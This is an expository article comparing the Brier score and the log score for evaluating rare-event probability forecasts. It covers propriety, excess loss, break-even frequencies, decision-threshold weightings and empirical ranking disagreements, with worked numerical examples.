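# Brier score or log score for rare-event probability forecasts, and when the log score is undefined

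## What do the Brier score and the log score measure?

A probability forecast for a yes/no event is a number q between 0 and 1, such as a 10% chance of rain tomorrow or a 1% chance that a borrower defaults this year. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single outcome is little evidence of how good a forecast was, since a 10% chance of rain is consistent with both a dry day and a wet one. Judging a forecaster, or choosing between two statistical models, therefore requires many forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the forecaster's score is the average of those numbers over all cases.

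Two of the most common scoring rules for yes/no events are the Brier score and the log score. For a single case they are:

- Brier score = (q − y)²
- Log score = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score, also called log loss or ignorance, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and each equals 0 only when the forecaster was certain and right. The Brier score is at most 1, but the log score has no upper limit and is infinite if the event happens after a forecast of exactly 0.

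| Forecast q | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.605 | 0.0101 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score about a quarter higher than a forecast of 10%, but a log score three times as high. Each tenfold cut in the forecast probability q adds ln 10, or about 2.303, to the log score of an event that happens. When the event does not happen, the Brier score is q² and the log score is close to q if q is small.

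Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe comparing two forecasters by averaging each one's scores and preferring the lower average. Both forecasters must have faced the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of cases mix the forecaster's performance with how predictable the cases were.

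### Origins, signs and scales

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). His version adds up squared differences over every category of outcome, including both "rain" and "no rain". With two categories the two squares are equal, so Brier's original score is twice (q − y)² and runs from 0 to 2. His worked example has ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19, which is 0.095 on the single-term scale. Both scales are still in use. The documentation for *brier_score_loss*, a function in the popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the 0-to-1 scale as the default for yes/no events and the 0-to-2 scale as the default for three or more classes.

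With three or more outcomes, a forecaster who gave less probability to what happened can get a better Brier score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread over the outcomes that did not occur. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 55% to a Brazil win and 45% to a draw. Another gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and gets the better Brier score. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, because q determines both probabilities.

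The logarithmic rule dates from 1952. Good (1992) suggested a method for "encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" in *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of a paper that grew out of a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. He also mentioned a connection with information theory. Some later authors use base-2 logarithms, as Roulston does in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*. Multiplying a base-2 score by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to natural logs.

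Papers also differ in the sign of the score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and use Brier's doubled scale. MacKay also treats higher scores as better but halves the sum of squares. Waghmare and Ziegel use losses, as they say most of the recent literature does. None of these choices affects which forecast a given rule favours, but a reader comparing scores from different papers can easily be off by a factor of two or read the ranking backwards.

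### Why both scores reward honesty

Brier worried about forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", meaning that they might study the scoring formula instead of the weather and report something other than what they believed. Whether a rule rewards this depends on expected scores. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − p times the score if it does not. A rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy first stated this idea clearly in 1956.

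Both scores are strictly proper, and it takes only a derivative to prove it. For the Brier score the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. For the log score the expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

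and its derivative is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so again the sign depends only on whether q lies below or above p, and the single minimum is at q = p. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, only the matching report has an expected loss of zero.)

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The most obvious one scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, with no logarithm, so an 80% forecast earns 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus presents this as a naive rule that is not proper. Written as a loss, the rule is the absolute error |y − q|, and the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include its failure as an exercise. The expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p), which is a straight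 line in q. If p is below one half, the line slopes upwards and the best report is q = 0, even when the risk is real. A forecaster who believes in a 1% risk expects to lose 0.0198 by reporting it and only 0.01 by reporting zero. Rare events nearly always have a probability below one half, so the rule would encourage forecasters to report zero for nearly all of them.

Some scoring rules are proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one, the zero-one score, which counts how often the outcome the forecaster called more likely fails to occur. Honest reporting never worsens the expected score under this rule, but a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% does just as well by reporting 40%, since both reports make "no event" the more likely outcome. The rule is therefore nearly useless for distinguishing between forecasts of rare events.

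A proper score rewards accuracy as well as honesty. If p is the true long-run frequency of the event, a forecaster who reports p will in the long run have a lower average loss than one who always reports some other number. But this guarantee applies only to the score itself, not to a prize that depends on the score in some other way. MacKay recalls leading a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A bonus paid only for beating a certain Brier score creates a similar temptation.

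### How much a wrong probability costs

Even the true probability p has a positive expected loss, because the outcome remains uncertain. Putting q = p into the formulas above gives p(1 − p) for the Brier score and −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the log score; the second expression is the Shannon entropy. No forecaster with the same information can expect to do better. Forecasters differ in their excess loss, which is how much worse a forecast q scores in expectation than p would.

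For the Brier score, subtraction gives

(q² − 2pq + p) − (p − p²) = (q − p)².

The excess loss is the squared error in the probability, whatever the true risk. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out how small this can be, since a forecast that is off by 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.01.

For the log score the same subtraction gives

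p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Unlike the squared error it depends on where p lies as well as on the gap between p and q, which is why the two scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders.

The log score's excess loss is also asymmetric. If the true probability p is 30% and the forecast q is 20%, the excess log loss is about 0.0282, but if the two are swapped, it is about 0.0257. The excess Brier loss is 0.01 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage which implies that, for a yes/no event, any proper score whose excess loss is symmetric in p and q must have an excess loss proportional to (q − p)², as the Brier score does.

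Roulston explains the log score through messages. Alice sits in a closed room, and Bob, outside, reports the weather to her in a code they agreed on in advance. An efficient code uses shorter messages for likelier outcomes, with an average of −log₂ q bits for an outcome they gave probability q. If they gave rain a 1% chance, a report of rain takes about 6.6 bits and a report of no rain about 0.015. On this reading, the log score is the information Alice still lacks after seeing the forecast, and the excess loss is the extra message length caused by basing the code on the wrong probabilities.

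A second interpretation of the log score matters more for fitting models. The sum of the log scores is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities given to the observed outcomes. If the cases are independent, that product is the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire record. Choosing the model with the lowest average log score on its training data is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular method of estimating probability distributions.

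### Base rates, calibration and rare events

The base rate is the long-run share of cases in which the event happens. A base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call the climatological forecast, gives this number every time. It is the natural minimum standard because it takes no skill at telling one case from another. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. On the single-term scale, a constant forecast of 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.21 and a constant 20% gets 0.22. The excess-loss formula gives the same difference of 0.01 when the observed frequency replaces p. Brier's own ten forecasts averaged 0.095, far better than either constant. The log scores for the constant forecasts are 0.611 for 30% and 0.639 for 20%.

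A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of q happen with frequency q. For example, it should rain on one in ten of the days with a 10% forecast of rain. The base-rate forecast is calibrated, but it gives dangerous and safe cases the same probability. Both scores reward calibration and the ability to separate cases, so neither measures calibration alone. Hoessly lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among the common misconceptions in clinical research. In his simulations of one medical setting, forecasts made by adding a bias of 0.1 to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.064. In another setting, forecasts that matched the true risks exactly had a median of 0.168. The biased forecasts got the lower score because the outcomes in their setting were easier to predict.

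For rare events, meaning those that happen in roughly one case in a hundred or fewer, a poor forecast can still have a low Brier score and a low log score. If every case carries a 1% risk, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected log score of 0.056. A forecaster who always says 10% has expected scores of about 0.018 and 0.127, which look excellent beside the 0.25 and 0.693 that a perfect forecaster would get for a fair coin. The relevant comparison is with the base-rate forecast on the same cases, which here is the perfect forecast of 1%. Compared with that forecast, always saying 10% not quite doubles the Brier score and more than doubles the log score.

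## Why do the two scores disagree about small probabilities?

For a single yes/no event, the Brier score and the log score both rank forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, as Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*.

Compared with a forecast of 0.01%, a forecast of 1% for a rare event scores slightly worse each time the event doesn't happen and much better the few times it does. The two scores can disagree about which forecast is better on average because they weigh those small losses and large gains differently.

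### Absolute error and relative error

Let r = q/p be the ratio of the forecast to the true probability, so that r = 10 means a forecast ten times too high. The excess Brier loss, (q − p)², then becomes

p²(r − 1)².

The excess log loss is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term equals −p ln r. If p and q are both small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which makes the second term close to q − p, or p(r − 1). The sum is about

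p(r − 1 − ln r).

The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasting 0.1% for a 0.2% risk adds the same expected penalty as forecasting 50.1% for a 50% risk. Under the log score, the first error adds nearly 200 times as much as the second, because 0.1% is only half of 0.2%.

The table shows the excess losses for an event with a true probability of 0.1%, or p = 0.001.

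| Forecast q | Ratio r = q/p | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.000000998 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.00000025 | 0.00019 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00031 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.000009 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0997 |

A forecast ten times too high raises the expected Brier score 100 times as much as one ten times too low. Because a forecast cannot go below zero, an underestimate can raise the expected score by at most p², which is one millionth when the true probability p is 0.001.

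For errors of the same ratio, the log score penalizes overestimating a small probability more than underestimating it. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0067 to the expected penalty per case, while a forecast of 0.01% adds only 0.0014. In 1,000 cases, the event happens once on average. Compared with forecasting the true probability, the 1% forecast reduces the penalty by 2.3 points on the one event but adds about 9.0 points over the 999 other cases. The 0.01% forecast adds 2.3 points on the event and removes 0.9 over the other cases.

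*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but the forecast closer to one half has the better expected log score. For a rare event, the overestimate therefore gets the better expected log score. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.05% has about twice the excess log loss of a forecast of 0.15%.

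The log penalty for low forecasts grows slowly and becomes extreme only as q approaches zero. Each tenfold cut in q adds at most p ln 10 to the expected loss, or 0.0023 in this example. A forecast would have to be about 2,300 times too low to add as much expected loss as one that is ten times too high, so the log score depends only roughly on relative error.

The difference between absolute and relative error also matters when cases carry different risks. Suppose half of the cases have a 10% risk and half have a 0.1% risk. Anna is right about the 10% cases but says 1% for the 0.1% cases. Ben says 12% for the 10% cases and is right about the others. Anna's mistake adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score of each case it affects, and Ben's adds 0.0004, so Anna has the better Brier score. Anna's mistake adds 0.0067 to the expected log score of each case it affects, and Ben's adds 0.0020, so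 Ben has the better log score. The scores disagree here even though both forecasters overestimated and neither gave a forecast close to zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in averaging losses over many rare events. Without a correction, the overall loss would depend mainly on the size of the true probabilities, rather than on the relative accuracy of the estimates. The log score reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The penalty for forecasting twice the true probability is 10,000 times as large for a 10% risk as for a 0.1% risk under the Brier score, and about 120 times as large under the log score. The paper proposes another proper score that corrects for scale and has an adjustable balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates.

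### Jewson's case against the Brier score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In his main example, an event has a probability of 1/10. One forecast is always 0 and the other is always 1/4. The expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecast of 0 scores better by 0.0125.

Jewson thought the Brier score was plainly wrong to rank a forecast of zero above one of 1/4 when the true probability is 1/10. He called the forecast of zero "a disaster", because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and each occurrence proves it wrong. His only objection to 1/4 was that it was not exactly right. He proposed using the likelihood instead, which for independent cases amounts to using the log score. The forecast of zero then has an infinite expected loss, while the expected loss for 1/4 is only about 0.072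 higher than for the true probability.

Jewson's second example has a probability of 1/1000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400. The Brier score again favours zero, and Jewson thought the problem became more striking as events became more extreme. But in both examples the higher forecast is two and a half times the true probability and has 2.25 times the excess Brier loss of the forecast of zero. The difference between the two expected scores shrinks from 0.0125 in the first example to 0.00000125 in the second.

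Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that if the true probability p is below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2p. The expected excess loss is the squared difference between the forecast and p, so it is p² for a forecast of zero and more than p² for any forecast above 2p. For an event with a 0.1% risk, a forecast of 0.21% therefore does worse in expectation than a forecast of zero. Serafini and colleagues used 0.1% in their own illustration because it is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the destructive earthquake there.

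They also tried a more realistic setting, a five-year earthquake forecast for Italy covering 8,993 map cells. They treated its probabilities as the truth and compared versions in which they had multiplied every probability by the same number. The Brier score favoured a version with every probability divided by 1,000 over one with every probability multiplied by four. The log score reversed that order. Serafini and colleagues attribute the reversal to the log score working with relative differences, but this doesn't fully explain it. By the formula above, if they had multiplied by ten instead of four, the log score would have penalised that more than dividing by 1,000, and so ranked the two versions in the same order as the Brier score.

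### Does the argument succeed?

Both scores are strictly proper, so if a third forecaster in Jewson's example had given the true probability, 1/10, both would have ranked that forecast first. They disagree only about how to order wrong forecasts. Hoessly defends the Brier score as a meaningful way to compare models on the same data, partly because it is strictly proper. That is correct, but it doesn't address Jewson's objection, because a strictly proper score can still order wrong forecasts badly, and in practice every forecast is somewhat wrong. Machete cites Savage's remark that any criterion for choosing between scoring rules must come from how actual forecasters depart from the ideal.

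The two scores can disagree in expectation about a pair of constant forecasts only if the true probability lies between them. Both expected losses rise steadily as a forecast moves away from the true probability in either direction, so the scores rank two underestimates, or two overestimates, in the same order. Machete proves that the scores must disagree about some pairs on opposite sides of the true probability, even when both errors are modest. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.1% and one forecast is 0.15%. A lower forecast has a better expected Brier score if it is above 0.05%, but a better expected log score only if it is above about 0.063%. A forecast of 0.06% therefore beats the 0.15% forecast on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score.

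Jewson acknowledged that he could not prove the Brier score wrong and was appealing to intuition. The intuition is strong when one of the forecasts is exactly zero, since zero means that the event cannot happen. MacKay similarly defends the infinite log penalty by noting that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt.

But the intuition is weaker when the low forecast is merely small. If the true probability is 10%, it is less clear whether 1% or 25% is the worse forecast. The log score still favours 25%, as it does against any forecast below about 2.3%. Between 3% and 25%, both scores favour 3%. In the example with a true probability of 1/1000, the log score favours 1/400 only over forecasts below about 0.027%. It is hard to claim a clear intuition about exactly where these boundaries should lie, so someone who thinks the log score puts them in the right place needs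 a further reason, such as how much false alarms harm the people using the forecast compared with misses. Jewson explicitly set aside cases where the user's decision is known in advance, and addressed only those who need a general measure.

He also wrote that the likelihood favours the forecast of 1/4 in every sample, but this is false when the event never happens. The forecast of zero then gave probability 1 to every outcome, so it has a perfect score under both rules. It receives the infinite penalty only once the event happens. With ten independent cases and a true probability of 1/10, the chance that the event never happens is about 35%.

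### The break-even rate for constant forecasts

In a real comparison, we know how often the event happened but not its true probability. Suppose one forecaster always gives the probability q1, another always gives a lower probability q2, and the event happens in a fraction f of the cases. The break-even rate is the value of f at which their average scores are equal. The higher forecast scores better than the lower one if f is above this rate, and worse if f is below it.

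The average Brier score of a constant forecast q is q² − 2qf + f. Setting the two averages equal gives q1² − q2² = 2f(q1 − q2), and dividing by q1 − q2 gives

f = (q1 + q2)/2.

This is the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. For the log score, the averages are equal when

f ln(q1/q2) = (1 − f) ln((1 − q2)/(1 − q1)).

The left side is what the higher forecast gains from the events, and the right side is what it loses in the other cases. If both forecasts are small, 1 − f is close to 1 and the logarithm on the right is close to q1 − q2, so the break-even rate is approximately

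f ≈ (q1 − q2)/ln(q1/q2).

Suppose one forecaster gives a rare event a small positive probability p on every occasion, and another gives it a higher but still small probability q. The Brier score favours q if the event's observed frequency is above the arithmetic mean of p and q. For the log score, the threshold is approximately their logarithmic mean, (q − p) / ln(q/p), which is always lower than the arithmetic mean. The log score therefore needs fewer occurrences to favour the higher forecast.

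Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get equal average Brier scores if the event happens in 0.505% of cases, and equal average log scores if it happens in about 0.216%. Over 10,000 cases, these break-even rates correspond to 50.5 and about 21.6 events. The 0.01% forecast scores better on both measures if there are 21 events or fewer, and the 1% forecast does if there are 51 or more. From 22 to 50 events, the two scores rank the forecasts in opposite orders. With 30 events, for example, the 1% forecast has a slightly worse average Brier score than the 0.01% forecast (0.00304 against 0.00300, where lower is better) but a clearly better average log score (0.0238 against 0.0277, where lower is also better).

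With 30 events, the observed frequency is 0.3%. The forecast of 0.01% is closer to it in absolute terms, off by 0.29 percentage points against 0.70 for the 1% forecast. But 0.01% is 30 times too low, while 1% is a little over three times too high. A score that depended only on the ratio would break even at the geometric mean of the two forecasts, 0.1%, or 10 events. The log score breaks even at 21.6 events, between that and the Brier score's 50.5.

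In a comparison of these two forecasts, one event counts as much as about 197 non-events under the Brier score and about 463 under the log score.

For small probabilities, the relative gap between the two break-even rates depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two forecasts. The table gives each rate as a multiple of the lower forecast.

| Higher forecast ÷ lower forecast | Brier break-even rate | Log break-even rate |
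|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 144.6 |

The two scores have little room to disagree when the forecasts are within a factor of two or three of each other. Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases, for which the break-even counts are 6.7 events under the Brier score and 6.1 under the log score. No whole number lies between these, so the scores agree at every possible count. Both favour the lower forecast if there are six or fewer events and the higher one if there are seven or more. With 100,000 cases, the break-even counts become 66.7 and 60.7, and the scores disagree for any count from 61 to 66, although chance alone could easily move the count across a gap that narrow.

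The two scores also tend to agree in real comparisons involving moderate probabilities. Bickel analysed five years of exams in which 1,030 Stanford students gave probabilities to four possible answers for each question. Total exam scores under the log rule and a quadratic rule equivalent to Brier's had a rank correlation of 0.991, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For individual questions, the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. Rare-event forecasts are very different from four-option exams because they can easily differ by a factor of 100. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score while Metaculus uses the log score, so the same set of rare-event forecasts could produce different rankings on the two sites.

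### The Brier score as an approximation of the log score

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argued for the log score on the grounds that a measure of forecast quality should be additive, strictly proper, and dependent only on what was actually observed, a condition he calls locality. For a yes/no event, locality does little to distinguish the two scores. Bickel cites a 1966 proof that the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer, but the proof applies only when there are more than two possible answers.

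Benedetti's other result bears more directly on the disagreement. He showed that for forecasts of a single event, the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the log score, meaning one that keeps terms up to the square of the error and drops the rest. One way to see the connection is to expand the excess log loss around the true probability. There is no constant or linear term, since the excess loss is zero and flat at q = p, and the expansion begins

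(q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) − (1 − 2p)(q − p)³/(3p²(1 − p)²) + …

The numerator of the leading term is the excess Brier loss. When the forecast is close to the true probability, the log score therefore behaves like the Brier score multiplied by 1/(2p(1 − p)). Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, accordingly interpret the Brier score as either an approximate measure of how well forecasts match observations or an exact measure of the forecasts' value to a particular population of users.

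For moderate probabilities, a single rescaling of the Brier score comes close to the log score for small errors, because the multiplier is 2 when p is 50% and still only about 2.4 when p is 30%. For rare events the multiplier changes quickly, from about 50 when p is 1% to about 500 when p is 0.1%, so no single rescaling fits both. This is why the two scores ranked Anna and Ben in opposite orders, even though each of them made only one kind of mistake.

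Even when every case has the same true probability p, the rescaled Brier value is close to the excess log loss only if the error is small relative to p, not just in absolute terms. For p = 0.1%, a forecast 10% too high or too low in relative terms has an excess log loss within about 7% of the rescaled Brier value. A forecast of twice the true probability has a rescaled Brier value of 0.00050 and an excess log loss of 0.00031. At ten times the true probability, the values are 0.041 and 0.0067, so the rescaled Brier value is about six times the excess log loss.

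When the forecast is below the true probability, the approximation is instead too small. For a forecast of 0.01% it gives 0.0004 when the actual excess is 0.0014, and for a forecast of zero it gives 0.0005 when the actual excess is infinite. This happens because the second-order term uses only the curvature of the log score at p. As q falls towards zero, the slope of −p ln q steepens without limit, while the slope of the squared error never exceeds 2p in size. Adding more terms of the series doesn't help with large overestimates of a rare event either, because the series stops converging once q exceeds 2p.

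## Which users does each score represent?

People often use a probability forecast to decide whether to take a precaution, such as evacuating a town. In the simplest model, the precaution costs the same whether or not the event happens, and an event that catches the user unprepared causes a loss of 1. If the precaution costs t, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above t, so t is the user's decision threshold. For example, if evacuating costs a thousandth of the loss from being caught unprepared, the threshold is 0.1%.

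A user with perfect foresight would pay t only when the event was coming. A false alarm costs t more than perfect foresight would, and a miss costs 1 − t more because the user loses 1 instead of t. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use this model in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and trace it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that every proper score is essentially a weighted sum of the losses of many such users, each with a different decision threshold. Proper scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold.

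### How users' losses add up to a score

Suppose many users receive the same forecast q, and let w(t) be the weight on users with threshold t. If the event happens, users with thresholds of q or more did nothing, and each loses 1 − t. If it does not happen, users with thresholds below q acted needlessly, and each loses t. The totals are

- ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt from t = q to t = 1, if the event happens
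- ∫ t w(t) dt from t = 0 to t = q, if it does not

With a constant weight of 2, these integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. With the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the integrands become 1/t and 1/(1 − t), and the integrals equal −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) uses a constant weight of 1 instead of 2, which halves every Brier score and changes no ranking.

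Any such total is proper, because a forecast equal to the true probability p leads every user to the better choice. If the forecast is some other number q, only the users with thresholds between p and q choose differently, and each of them expects to lose |t − p| more than necessary. The excess loss is therefore the integral of |t − p| w(t) between p and q. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof of this formula and of its converse, that every smooth proper score has such a weight. Write L₁(q) for the loss if the event happens and L₀(q) for the loss if it does not. A proper score minimizes p L₁(q) + (1 − p) L₀(q) at q = p, so the derivative is zero there, and

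−L₁′(p)/(1 − p) = L₀′(p)/p.

The common value of the two sides is the weight w(p). For the Brier score, L₀′(p) is 2p, so the weight is 2. For the log score, L₀′(p) is 1/(1 − p), so the weight is 1/(p(1 − p)).

### How much weight each threshold gets

The table gives the total weight on each of several ranges of thresholds. The Brier weights here add up to 1 over all thresholds, but the log weights have an infinite total, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

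| Thresholds | Brier weight | Log weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0009 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.2 | 0.81 |

Under the Brier score, users with thresholds from 40% to 60% get about 22 times as much weight as users with thresholds from 0.1% to 1%. Under the log score, the first group gets about a third as much weight as the second. As Flores and colleagues point out, the log score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, ln(t/(1 − t)), so each tenfold range of small thresholds gets nearly the same weight.

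The Brier score treats all users equally only if an unprotected event causes every user the same loss, which is the assumption behind the weights above. If a false alarm causes every user the same loss instead, a miss causes (1 − t)/t times as much loss as a false alarm, and the weights must be multiplied by t. The Brier weight becomes 2t. The log weight becomes 1/(1 − t), which is nearly constant for small thresholds, so the log score then treats users with low thresholds nearly equally. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation requires the loss from an unprotected event to stay the same as the threshold varies.

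### An evacuation and a purchase

Suppose an official will evacuate a town if the risk of a disaster is above 0.1%. The true risk is 0.2%, so evacuating is the right decision. Of two forecasts, 0.05% and 0.5%, only the second leads to an evacuation. The 0.05% forecast nevertheless does better on the Brier score, with an excess loss of 0.00000225 against 0.000009. The 0.5% forecast does better on the log score, with an excess loss of 0.00117 against 0.00127.

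But the log score doesn't represent this official exactly either. If the higher forecast were 1%, it would still lead to the right decision, but its excess log loss would be 0.0048, and the 0.05% forecast would score better on both measures. The log score would be worse for the 1% forecast because it also accounts for users with thresholds between 0.2% and 1%, who would take precautions they didn't need.

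A company that will buy a machine if it is more likely than not to win a contract has a threshold of 50%, so it would make the same decision at 0.05%, 0.5% or 1%. A forecast of 45% when the true probability is 55% would lead it to the wrong decision. That forecast has an excess Brier loss of 0.01 and an excess log loss of 0.020. Its penalty is larger than that of the 0.05% forecast that misled the official, by a factor of about 4,400 under the Brier score and 16 under the log score.

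How bad each mistake is depends on how much the user stands to lose. The company expects to lose 0.05 of what being unprepared for the contract would cost it, and the official expects to lose 0.001 of the cost of the disaster. The official's mistake costs more if the disaster would cost more than 50 times as much as being unprepared for the contract. The weight on a threshold therefore has to reflect both how many users have that threshold and how much they stand to lose.

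### The beta family and a test on world events

Buja and colleagues proposed a family of scores with the weights

w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. If α is smaller than β, low thresholds get more weight than high ones. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β concentrates the weight around it. Someone serving the evacuation official could choose α = 1 and β = 999, which gives an average threshold of 0.1% and puts less than a ten-thousandth of the weight above 1%.

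Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, used this family to test how much the choice of score matters. Their data came from a website where members of the public forecast world events. It covered more than 1,000 people and over 200 questions, but people chose which questions to answer, so few had answered the same ones. They found ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions. The table gives the ten people's average scores, with ranks in brackets. The last column uses α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasizes thresholds around 75%.

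| Forecaster | Brier | Log | α = 9, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 (1) | 0.61 (3) | 0.05 (2) |
| 9 | 0.15 (2) | 0.78 (5) | 0.06 (4) |
| 1 | 0.16 (3) | 1.08 (10) | 0.05 (3) |
| 5 | 0.17 (4) | 0.49 (1) | 0.07 (5) |
| 6 | 0.20 (5) | 1.00 (9) | 0.10 (6) |
| 7 | 0.20 (6) | 0.58 (2) | 0.04 (1) |
| 8 | 0.21 (7) | 0.99 (8) | 0.11 (7) |
| 2 | 0.23 (8) | 0.70 (4) | 0.12 (8) |
| 4 | 0.31 (9) | 0.94 (7) | 0.15 (9) |
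| 10 | 0.31 (10) | 0.87 (6) | 0.16 (10) |

Across the ten forecasters, the rank correlation between the Brier score and the log score was 0.15, compared with the 0.991 that Bickel found for total exam scores. Forecaster 1 came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, but leaving that person out raises the correlation only to 0.38. The choice of score also affects how many forecasters appear to have any skill, since two did worse than someone who always says 50% under the Brier score and seven did under the log score.

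Merkle and Steyvers explain that forecaster 1 tended to give extreme probabilities and that the log score heavily penalized the wrong ones. They could not share the original forecasts, but they published artificial ones with similar properties. In the artificial data, three events happen, and forecaster 1 gives two of them a probability of zero. Merkle and Steyvers replaced zeros with 0.0001 to avoid infinite scores, so each of these two forecasts adds 9.21 to forecaster 1's total log score. Together they make up about four fifths of that total, so the size of the penalty depends largely on the choice of 0.0001.

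Ten people and 21 questions are a very small sample. Merkle and Steyvers picked the ten because they answered overlapping sets of questions, and note that the correlations might change less with more forecasters. The result shows that the two scores can disagree strongly on real forecasts, but it is poor evidence of how often they do.

The second comparison tested the average forecast against each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions, using only the questions that person had answered. Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of them (83%). Under a score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333 (53%). That score has an average threshold of about 10% and mainly penalizes low forecasts for events that happen. Most questions asked about a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict. The average forecast was good at predicting no change but gave low probabilities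 to some changes that did occur, while individuals predicted change more often.

In this comparison, the average beat just over 80% of individuals under both the Brier score and the log score. Unlike the third score, both give a threshold of t the same weight as a threshold of 1 − t, so switching from Brier to log may not be enough for someone who cares only about low thresholds.

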